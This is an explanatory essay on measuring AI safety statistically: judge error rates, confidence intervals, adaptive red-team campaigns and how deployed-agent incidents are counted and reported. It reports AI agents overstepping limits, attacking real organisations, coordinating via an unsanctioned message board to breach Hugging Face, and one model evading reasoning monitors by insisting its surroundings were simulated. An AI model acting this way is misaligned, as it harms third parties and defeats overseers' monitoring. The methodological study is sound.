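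The correction also widens the margin of error. Dividing by 0.60 turns a margin of three percentage points into five, and the uncertainty in the two error rates widens it further. If the judge flags harmless responses at the same rate as harmful ones, its verdicts contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

False positives inflate the measured failure rate most when failures are rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 responses are harmful, and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. It flags 45 of the harmful responses and 199 of the harmless ones, so about four in five flags are wrong, and the measured failure rate is 2.4% when the true rate is 0.5%.

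Judges make different mistakes on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of responding safely, which both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often marked as harmful. The judges rarely made that mistake with other models. Another study found lower attack success rates for models that gave longer replies, possibly because the judge's errors varied with length. Judge errors can also vary by attack. Some jailbreaks add strings of nonsense characters to a request, and a judge may mistake a confused reply for a success, making the attack seem more effective than it is.

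### Checking a judge against people

To estimate a judge's errors, a developer can ask people to label a sample of responses from each system without seeing the judge's verdicts or the system's name. The sample must include responses that the judge passed. Checking only the flagged responses removes false positives but doesn't find the failures the judge missed, so it can only lower the measured failure rate.

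Suppose a judge flags 60 of 1,000 responses. Experts check all 60 and a random 200 of the rest:

| Judge's verdict | Responses | Checked | Found harmful | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Passed | 940 | 200 | 4 | About 19 |

The estimated rate is 6.4%. The judge's figure of 6.0% was close only because its 15 false alarms nearly cancelled out its roughly 19 misses, which might not happen with another system. A developer who had checked only the flagged responses would have published 4.5%. Most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the misses from just four harmful responses among the 200 passed responses checked. Allowing for chance, the judge could have missed anywhere from 5 to 47, which puts the true rate between 5.0% and 9.2%. Checking more of the passed responses would narrow that range.

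Developers also improve their judges after publication. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered a score on a test of difficult exam questions from 53.1% to 53.0% because a better cheating detector found three cases the original had missed. The change was tiny, and the test measured ability rather than safety. A developer can make such corrections only if it has kept the responses.

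Two judges can agree on most responses and still give very different rates. Suppose both grade the same 1,000 responses. They both flag 40, the first alone flags another 10, and the second alone flags another 50. The first judge's rate is 5% and the second's is 9%. The rate is 4% if both must flag a response and 10% if either is enough. The judges agree on 94% of the responses, but mainly because there are 900 that neither flagged. Of the 100 that at least one judge flagged, they agree on only 40. The developer should publish both judges' rates and have people settle the 60 disputed cases.

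Judges sometimes disagree about a response because the scoring criterion is unclear. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a judge's accuracy has no clear meaning until someone has defined the unwanted behaviour precisely, which is especially hard for contested harms such as stereotyping and hate speech. If experts keep disagreeing about one kind of reply, the developer should clarify the criterion and rescore every response, including those on which the judges agreed. Two AI judges can agree and both be wrong, for example if neither notices harmful instructions that follow a warning.

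### Anthropic's recommendations

A judge can also score accurately against the wrong criterion. Many tests count a refusal as safe and an answer as unsafe. In its November 2026 recommendations on safety evaluations, Anthropic proposes asking more broadly whether the model did the right thing given a specific input. This covers both harmful requests and innocent questions that carry a high risk, such as one about the dose of a drug.

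Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports the company's main example, a model that refuses every question about suicide and self-harm. It would do well on a refusal test but would leave a person in crisis without support or directions to human help. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests while withholding the practical details that would enable harm.

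Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. A developer who measured only the first could improve the score by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. The hypothetical email filter had a similar problem, because the assistant also refused more of the user's own tasks when the filter was on.

Another recommendation is to check AI graders against human experts. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that, according to Anthropic, AI graders may overlook harmful information or favour longer answers and models from their own developer. They may also pass a dangerous response because it includes a warning. Anthropic suggests involving subject experts such as psychologists and biologists, who can also describe a good response.

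Business Standard also mentions an Anthropic benchmark in which a model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. That figure doesn't show how accurate safety graders are, because the benchmark involves judging research proposals, a different and probably more subjective task than spotting harmful instructions.

Anthropic asks developers to report statistical uncertainty so that readers can tell a real improvement from noise. According to Ryan, this is one of the company's three priorities, along with defining the measure before testing and validating the graders. This is good advice, but a developer could follow it without publishing the judge's error rates. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend publishing the judge's performance for each system and attack method, which they say jailbreaking studies rarely do.

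The usual margin of error doesn't account for differences caused by the test's format. Anthropic warns that results can change when a test uses multiple-choice instead of open-ended questions, or lists the answers in a different order.

### Confidence intervals for small counts

Even with a perfect judge, a model that fails 1% of the time won't fail exactly once in every hundred prompts. A confidence interval gives the range of true failure rates that fit the observed count reasonably well.

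For small counts, the safest choice is the exact binomial, or Clopper–Pearson, interval. If a model fails on four of 328 prompts, the observed rate is 1.2% and the exact 95% interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. In a test of this size, four or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 3.09%, and four or more would occur only 2.5% of the time if it were 0.33%. Over many repeated tests, at least 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate.

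The simpler formula in most introductory textbooks gives about 0.03% to 2.4% for the same result, which is too low at both ends. When there are no failures, it gives a margin of error of zero, as if the test had proved that the model never fails.

### Results with no failures

The exact method has a simple form when a test finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent prompts all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that still fits the result, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

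p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. The AdvBench set of harmful requests has 520 prompts. If a model passes them all, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.58% on its failure rate, and the exact formula gives 0.57%, or about one in 174.

This limit is one-sided, so it bounds the rate only from above. A two-sided 95% interval for the same result would have an upper limit of 0.71%, so the developer should say which it is using. Both limits hold only if the judge misses no harmful responses. If the judge catches only 80% of them, the one-sided limit rises from 0.57% to 0.72%.

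The developer can then claim, with 95% confidence, that the model fails on fewer than 0.57% of requests like those in the test. It can't claim that the model never fails. Whether 0.57% is low enough depends on the harm. Kaur, in a preprint with no other authors, calculates how often a model would pass every prompt by luck at several assumed harm rates:

| True harm rate | No failures in 520 prompts | No failures in 2,100 | No failures in 10,000 |
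|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

A model with a 1% harm rate would almost never pass all 520 prompts, so a clean result is good evidence that the rate is below 1%. At 0.1%, the model would pass them all more often than not. At 0.01%, it would do so about 95% of the time, so a clean result is almost no evidence that the rate is below 0.01%. A rate of 0.01% still means about 100 harmful responses in a million requests.

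Kaur also measures how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a regulator thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 520 prompts with no failures, the lower rate is about 14 times as likely as the higher one. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the lower rate is only 1.3 times as likely.

A regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay would want odds of 100 to one that the model is safe. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

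Kaur uses these results to argue against critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless. At a 1% harm rate, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. Both results are reassuring because a model with a 1% harm rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so even one failure suggests that the true rate is nearer 0.5%.

The comparison matters less for a harm so serious that one case would be too many. A reproducible failure shows that the model is capable of causing that harm, and no number of tests without failures can prove a model incapable of it.

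Kaur assumed the harm rates in the table because few published estimates exist for leading models, so a developer can't tell which row applies to, for instance, help with a biological weapon. For the rarest harms, a bigger benchmark may not be practical. Kaur calculates that if a developer can run at most 100,000 prompts and the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a result with no failures can't even double the odds that the safer rate is the true one. The developer would need another kind of evidence.

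### Prompts that resemble one another

These calculations treat every prompt as a separate piece of evidence. But benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a group, and ρ (the Greek letter rho) measures how similar the results are within a group. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if every prompt in a group gets the same result. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

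| Prompts per template | ρ | Design effect | Effective size of a 520-prompt test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 520 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 274 |
| 25 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 153 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 52 |

With an effective size of 153, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 2%, more than three times the original 0.57%. This is only a rough guide. Kaur warns against putting an effective size into the exact formula, which needs a whole number of independent trials. It is better to publish the exact interval on the original count alongside an interval from a model that accounts for the groups, such as a beta-binomial model.

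If a test has no failures, the developer can't use its data to estimate ρ, which measures how similar the results within a group are, because every result is the same. The developer has to take ρ from an earlier test that did have failures, or show the limit for several plausible values of ρ.

Tests of agents need the same care, since ten runs of each of 20 tasks are not equivalent to one run of each of 200 tasks. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, as saying that moving from a model to a system to several agents adds many sources of variance to the final result.

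Repeated responses to one prompt cause the same problem. In its 2023 card for Claude 2, Anthropic counted flagged prompts rather than harmful responses, so the exact interval calculated above for four in 328 applies only to prompts.

If one harmful response out of the five sampled was enough to flag a prompt, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or between 0.24% and 1.2% of all responses. Kaur notes that, according to the card, about half of the sampled responses were affected in one of the four cases, so the true rate is probably above 0.24%.

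The total number of harmful responses would give the rate but not its margin of error, because the five responses to each prompt are not independent. If the correlation between responses to the same prompt (ρ) were 0.5, the design effect would be 3, and the 1,640 responses would give about as much precision as 547 independent ones. Publishing the number of harmful responses for each prompt would have let readers calculate both the rate and its margin of error.

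### Comparing two systems

It takes far fewer prompts to put an upper limit on one model's failure rate than to show that a new model is safer than an old one. The number needed for a comparison depends on statistical power, which is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. If p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates, each model needs roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

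independent prompts. The value of z₁ is 1.645 if the developer accepts a 5% risk of announcing an improvement that isn't there, and z₂ is 0.84 for a power of 80%. To detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%, the formula gives the 3,679 prompts per model that Kaur reports. If the developer also wants to detect a rise, z₁ becomes 1.96 and the number increases to 4,670.

| Failure rate | Clean prompts needed to show that one model is below it | Prompts per model needed to detect a halving |
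|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 3,679 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 37,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | About 371,000 |

The test sizes in the middle column are minimums, because they are enough only if every prompt passes. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% would complete 299 prompts without a failure only 22% of the time, so a developer who expects a few failures should plan a larger test.

Existing benchmarks are mostly too small for comparisons at these rates. Kaur estimates that AdvBench has a 22.6% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. It would be just as likely to miss a rise from 0.5% to 1%. A developer who finds "no significant difference" on a small test has therefore not shown that the new model is as safe as the old one. The benchmarks do better when failures are more common. At a starting rate of 8%, four of the eight that Kaur examined are large enough to detect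 a halving.

Small counts can also make an improvement look more certain than it is. Suppose an old model fails on three of 520 prompts and its successor fails on none. If the two were equally safe, each of the three failures would be equally likely to come from either model, and all three would come from the old one about one time in eight, so the developer shouldn't announce that it has eliminated the problem.

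It can help to give both models the same prompts and look only at those on which the results differ. If the old model alone fails on 12 prompts and the new model alone fails on three, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time between equally safe models. When both models tend to fail on the same prompts, this method needs fewer prompts than the formula suggests.

Testing more prompts doesn't correct for a judge whose error rates differ between models. Suppose two models both fail on 1% of prompts, and the judge catches 90% of failures in each. If the judge's false positive rate is 0.5% for one model and 1.5% for the other, the expected reported failure rates are 1.4% and 2.4%. A larger test would make this false difference look more convincing.

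### Adaptive campaigns

Suppose an expert sends a model 100 adaptive messages in one campaign, and none gets past its safeguards. The campaign is only one trial, because the messages depend on one another. The upper limit on the success rate is therefore 95%, since an attack that works 95% of the time still fails once in 20. Treating the messages as 100 independent trials would wrongly lower that limit to 3%.

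To get a second trial, the developer has to start again with a different expert, or a different random seed for an automated attacker, and carry nothing over from the first campaign. Ten independent campaigns without a success would lower the upper limit to 26%. This limit applies to the success rate per campaign, so the developer can't compare it directly with a failure rate per prompt.

A single failed attack campaign can be strong evidence that a model is acceptable if the attacker is much more likely to break unsafe models than acceptable ones. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, an attacker breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so the attacker is nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one. To get equally strong evidence from a benchmark that a model's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%, a developer would need about 4,400 prompts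 with no harmful responses.

If the attacker still breaks 90% of unsafe models but also breaks 85% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign is only 1.5 times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. A failed campaign is then much weaker evidence that the model is acceptable.

A developer can estimate the 90% by running the same kind of campaign against a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against them. The 10% is harder to estimate because it requires models already known to be acceptable. If the model under test recognises the campaign as a test and hides what it can do, the attacker's success rate against the reference model will overstate how much a failed campaign proves.

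## Counting incidents in deployed systems

In a test, the developer decides how many attempts to make and so knows the denominator in advance. Once customers are using the system, nobody plans the attempts, most sessions go unwatched, and some incidents take months to surface. A developer's incident count therefore depends on how much people use the system and how hard the developer looks for incidents, as well as on how the system behaves.

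The developer should fix its counting rules in advance, as it would for a test. Suppose the hypothetical email assistant has now launched. Its plan might look like this:

| Entry | What the developer writes down |
|---|---|
| Event | The assistant tries to send private content to an address the user did not name |
| Severity | Blocked before sending; sent without known harm; sent with harm to someone |
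| Unit | One session in which the event happened, with a note linking sessions hit by the same attacker |
| Exposure | All sessions, and monitored sessions |
| Detection | An automatic monitor checks a random sample and a person confirms each flag; user complaints go in a separate row |
| Dates | When it happened, when someone first noticed a sign, when staff confirmed it, when the affected people heard |
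| Revision | Every report recalculates the earlier quarters and keeps the old figures next to the new ones |

### Choosing what counts as one incident

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 unsanctioned actions, in which agents went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations.

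| | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (20.9%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (2.9%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 (8.2%) | 19 |

The 8.2% is the share of runs that went wrong. Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs gives 15.6%, but this is not a share of runs, because one run can include several actions. AISI warns that the 19 actions "were not separate incidents", since most came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

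The 8.2% rate is an average over models that behaved very differently. Later agents also found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent and a standard confidence interval would be too narrow. AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters and left internet access open, so none of these rates applies to the products customers use.

The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. METR and Redwood Research investigated, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and 700 of them joined the attack. This is one incident if we count breached companies and 700 if we count attacking agents. It could also be three, because *The Hugging Face incident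 and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the agents also entering a customer's application on another cloud platform and, later, one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Dividing 700 by 1,200 gives 58%, which is a poor estimate of how often OpenAI's agents misbehave, because the 1,200 agents had already found the message board and OpenAI supplied transcripts that focused on the week of the attack.

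Fortune (2026) describes an incident whose size depends even more on the unit counted. Independent researchers found that AI agents, which they linked to OpenAI, had made more than 15,000 edits to a little-used German programming wiki over about two months. This would be the largest incident of the year if measured by edits, but only one website was affected.

A developer's main incident count should use the same unit as its measure of exposure. If it measures use in sessions, it should count sessions with an incident and list the organisations, agents and actions involved next to that figure.

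### Near misses, internal use and testing

An incident count can also mix events with very different consequences. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates realised harm from demonstrated weaknesses. Its realised cases include one from July 2025, in which a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The paper classes this case as demonstrated because nobody documented harm to a customer.

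In a near miss, the system actually does the unwanted thing, but something stops the harm. In AISI's most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm but thought that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. A report that counts only harm would show zero for this exercise. Adding near misses to completed breaches would exaggerate the damage, so near misses need their own row.

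It also matters whether an incident happened in testing or in customer use, because most of the best-known cases of 2026 happened in testing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models gaining access to three organisations' systems while attempting security exercises. The OpenAI agent that entered the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, was working on an internal test, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A count restricted to customer sessions would leave out all of these incidents. Dividing them by the number of customer sessions would be just as wrong, because they had no chance to occur in those sessions, so they should be divided by the number of test runs instead.

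Internal use, such as a company's own engineers giving a model access to their code, needs a third row with its own measure of exposure, perhaps agent-hours. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive dated 2 September, Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained that the company had not said how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container.

### Exposure

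Suppose the email assistant has these results in its first two quarters, with monitors watching a random sample of sessions:

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Detected incidents | 12 | 18 |
| Sessions | 3 million | 9 million |
| Share monitored | 20% | 10% |
| Monitored sessions | 600,000 | 900,000 |
| Detected incidents per million sessions | 4 | 2 |
| Detected incidents per million monitored sessions | 20 | 20 |
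| Estimated incidents in all sessions | 60 | 180 |

The developer could detect incidents only in monitored sessions, where the rate stayed at 20 per million. A critic would therefore be wrong to call the assistant more dangerous because the count of detected incidents rose by half, and the developer would be wrong to call it twice as safe because the rate across all sessions halved. The estimated total tripled because use tripled. A user deciding whether to open the assistant cares about the rate, while a regulator worried about harm to the public also needs the total.

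Small counts can change a lot by chance. If incidents are independent, the 95% interval for the ratio of the second quarter's rate to the first quarter's is about 0.46 to 2.3. The true rate could have halved or doubled, so the developer should say that it found no clear change.

The calculation depends on assumptions that the report has to state:

- The monitored sessions are a random sample. If the developer had switched to watching its riskiest accounts in the second quarter, 20 per million would overstate the rate for everyone else, and the quarters would not be comparable.
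- Monitoring is the only source of detections. If six of the 18 incidents came from complaints about unmonitored sessions, the monitored rate would be 12 in 900,000, or 13 per million.
- The monitor catches the same share of incidents in both quarters. A monitor that always misses half would put both true rates at 40 per million and leave the comparison intact, but an improved monitor would make an unchanged assistant look worse.

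The unit of exposure can matter as much as the share monitored. Suppose the average session lasted 10 minutes in the first quarter and 30 minutes in the second, because customers started giving the assistant longer jobs. Monitored time would rise from 100,000 hours to 450,000, and the hourly rate would fall by two thirds, from 12 incidents per 100,000 hours to four, even though the risk per session stayed the same. Developers of agents should publish both rates, since sessions are likely to keep getting longer.

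### How incidents come to light

If a developer describes how it detects incidents, readers can judge which ones it could have missed. The description should cover the share of activity monitored, whether monitoring happens live or afterwards, what the monitor looks for, and how many incidents the developer learned of in other ways.

The 2026 cases came to light in different ways. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems through general monitoring that was not built to watch the evaluation. Outside researchers found the edits to the German wiki. Anthropic found its three incidents by searching old transcripts, a search it began two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Australia's government had not noticed the Medicare access either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI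 agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will ask why.

These disclosures came close together partly because one prompted the search that led to the next. A plot by publication date would appear to show a sudden rise in incidents in the summer of 2026, but some had happened months earlier, and the rise would partly reflect when companies started looking.

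Detection can miss the most important incidents. Anthropic later tested whether its new monitors would have caught its first three incidents. Monitors that examine a model's written reasoning after the event caught all but the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the most worrying. They missed it because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Separate monitors that block actions live caught this kind of behaviour reliably. A developer that relied only on after-the-event monitors would have undercounted its incidents and omitted the worst one.

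A good way to measure what share of incidents a monitor catches is to plant known ones. The developer inserts, for example, 100 staged incidents into the monitored sessions and publishes how many the monitor finds. Staged incidents may be easier to spot than real ones, so the result is probably an upper limit on the share of real incidents it catches.

### Dates of occurrence and discovery

An incident has at least two dates, and they can be months apart.

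| | Happened | Developer or tester found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's exercise | 25–28 July | 28 July | Up to 3 days |
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | 20 July | 7 to 9 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 54 days |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April onwards | 24 July | About 3 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | About 7 months |

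The discovery date isn't always obvious. For Hugging Face, the table uses the day OpenAI linked the breach to its own agents, although Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. But in late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, and on 5 July the company opened a security incident over related activity. OpenAI says it did not understand the wider implications at the time. It had its first warning sign more than six weeks before the breach. A report should therefore give the dates of both the first sign and confirmation.

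The time between discovering an incident and notifying the affected party is a separate measure. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI discovered the Medicare access on 11 August and emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, 30 days later, on 10 September. The access had already gone undiscovered for 54 days. ITPro reports that OpenAI attributed the 30-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Anthropic notified its partner and the affected organisations three days after identifying its first three incidents. Reporting a single 84-day delay for Medicare would combine a monitoring problem with a communication problem, and the two need different fixes.

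Slow discovery also makes recent quarters look better than they were. Suppose 20 incidents happen every quarter, and the developer finds 12 by the end of the quarter and the other eight over the following six months. Each new report would show 12 incidents in the latest quarter and up to 20 in the older ones, so safety would always seem to be improving. Insurers face the same problem with accidents that customers have not yet claimed for, and they estimate the missing claims from past delays. An AI developer can do the same once it has enough history. Until then, it can mark the latest quarter as incomplete, or compare quarters by counting only the incidents found by the end of each one.

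### Revising past counts

A developer that finds an old incident should add it to the count for the quarter in which it happened and explain why the figure changed. Anthropic's revision is a useful example because the company published the size of both searches.

| | First disclosure, 30 July | After the wider search |
|---|---|---|
| Searched | 141,006 runs | About 481 million transcripts |
| Incidents | 3 | 4 |
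| Runs involved in the incidents | 6 | 7 |
| Runs involved, as a share of everything searched | 1 in 23,501 | About 1 in 69 million |

The first search had missed a set of transcripts involving internet access, which Anthropic found in August while preparing material for METR. One contained a fourth incident, from January, with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them.

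The last row of the table shows why the size of a search is a bad denominator. When Anthropic widened its search, it found one more incident, yet the apparent rate fell by a factor of almost 3,000. The wider search included training logs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and most of those transcripts showed no sign that the model could have reached an outside system. The 141,006 runs are closer to the actual exposure, though they leave out runs that the first search missed. The 481 million transcripts are good evidence of how thoroughly Anthropic looked, so they belong in the description of how incidents were detected.

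Anthropic says that the wider search found no other cases of "similar or worse severity", which does not rule out milder ones. A developer that sets a severity threshold should also publish the number of cases below it, because otherwise raising the threshold would make the model look safer.

Anthropic revised its explanation as well as its count. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. If Anthropic had published a table of incidents by cause, this change would have moved some incidents to a different row even though no new ones had occurred.

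Revisions are easiest to follow when the old version stays visible. OpenAI (2026) added updates dated 29 July and 26 August at the top of its first disclosure about Hugging Face, and Anthropic noted on 3 August that it had corrected the name of an evaluation. Developers also should not wait for a final account before publishing. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations to establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards active. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests that narrower first investigations could supply the basic facts sooner.

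### Public incident registries

Public incident registries can't reliably be used to compare companies, even though they collect incidents from many developers. The Agent Incident Registry explains unusually clearly why not.

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press. They found 602 candidate records and kept 487 after merging 115 duplicates. A record can cover a single event or a whole campaign with thousands of victims. They state that none of their counts estimates incidence, prevalence, vendor risk or how well safeguards work, because the registry samples what people disclose and has no usage figures.

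Their own results show how much the measured share of harmful incidents depends on which sources are included. Real harm occurred in 81 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, or 24%. A single security researcher's website supplied 75 of those records, none of which involved real harm. Without that website the share rises to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40%.

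| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

A year in which researchers publish more demonstrations would lower the overall share with harm, even if harm in the world were increasing.

Dates in a registry can mislead too. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is a single entry in the OECD's incident monitor. It is dated 1 September but covers breaches of three organisations between April and July, so someone counting entries by month would record one incident, in September.

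Older registries operate despite these limits. NASA, which runs a voluntary reporting system for aviation safety, states that the reports cannot show how often a problem occurs or give a stable trend. A public database of security breaches carries a warning that disclosure laws skew its contents towards the organisations those laws cover. As AI reporting laws take effect, they are likely to skew AI incident records in the same way.

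Registries are still useful for finding out what can go wrong. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a prompt injection test whose 1,054 cases all involve an attacker. In the registry, 92 records describe failures without one. A developer relying on InjecAgent alone would never check whether an agent might delete a database unprompted. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could influence the cases they collect, but InjecAgent would have this gap regardless.

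### Rates based on use

A few developers have published rates with real use as the denominator. The best known come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated how often conversations show signs of a mental health crisis:

| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
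| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people a week. The problem looks smaller as a share of messages, because people in distress also send messages about other things and most users never send a worrying one.

The two figures in the second row also describe different events. The share of users covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts, so one can't serve as a check on the other.

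The weekly figure also doesn't show how many users are affected over a year. The yearly share of users would still be 0.15% if the same people showed these signs every week, but about 8% if they were different people each week. A developer could show which is closer to the truth by publishing monthly and yearly figures next to the weekly one.

A classifier that wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand would add 0.1 percentage points to the estimate, two thirds of the published 0.15%. OpenAI cautioned that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in how it measures them could change the numbers significantly. Its estimates are best read as orders of magnitude. If the estimate later fell from 0.15% to 0.10%, a stricter classifier could account for the entire drop.

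These figures also measure what users said, whereas a safety rate would measure how ChatGPT replied. On replies, OpenAI estimated that an updated model fell short of the company's guidelines 65% to 80% less often across several mental health topics. A relative reduction is hard to interpret without the starting rate. A 65% fall could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, which is a large difference when more than a million people a week are affected. OpenAI also reported that the new model met its standards in 91% of a set of conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. Those conversations were chosen to be difficult, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

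A more complete report would give the number of sensitive conversations in a random sample, the number in which the model responded badly, and the results of checking both counts against human reviewers' judgments.

### Reporting duties in the EU, California and New York

Three laws require developers of the most capable models to report incidents to a regulator.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
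|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large developers of frontier models |
| In effect | Since August 2025 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| What triggers a report | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | A critical safety incident, usually involving injury, death or catastrophic harm | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California |
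| Deadline | Without undue delay; a voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days by type | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| What becomes public | No routine publication of reports | Anonymised annual summaries from 2027 | Annual reports from a new state office |

The EU's code of practice gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The EU's AI Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring.

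California sets a high threshold for what counts as an incident. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if someone is hurt or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, and the law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category, which doesn't require injury, is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

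Most of the 2026 cases caused no known injury, so they would probably fall outside California's injury categories. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents in the Hugging Face breach met the test for deception. The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches seems a closer fit. A regulator in any of the three jurisdictions could receive no reports in a year that contained every incident in this section's tables, so a legal count of zero would be weak evidence of safety.

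The laws also count their deadlines from discovery or a similar point. If California's 15-day limit had applied to the Medicare access, it would have run from 11 August to 26 August, ending about two weeks before OpenAI told Services Australia. The 54 days before discovery would not have counted, and a developer that never looks for incidents would never miss the deadline. All three laws direct reports to a regulator and leave it to other rules whether the organisation whose system was entered is told.

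California law does partly cover internal use. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, by default every three months. These summaries aren't automatically public, and a risk assessment can't replace a count of actual incidents.

### Whether candid developers look worse

Developers can object that publishing all of this would punish honest companies. A company that monitors widely and reports near misses will record more incidents than one that does neither, and journalists and competitors will compare the totals. Kumar and colleagues observe the same effect in their registry, where vendors with mature disclosure programmes become more visible.

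The objection is largely right about raw counts. Anthropic would have had no incidents to report in July if it had not searched, because the two organisations it reached had noticed nothing. One consequence of reporting them was a letter in which a congressman called its answers insufficient.

Dividing incidents by the number of monitored sessions corrects part of the unfairness in comparing developers. Suppose two developers each have a million sessions and the same true rate of 20 incidents per million, but one monitors half of its sessions and the other monitors 5%. The first will find about ten incidents. The second will find about one, and more than a third of the time it will find none. Per monitored session, both have the same expected rate. If the second developer finds no incidents, that mostly reflects how little it monitored. With 50,000 monitored sessions, the rule of three still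 gives an upper limit of about 60 incidents per million, three times the first developer's rate.

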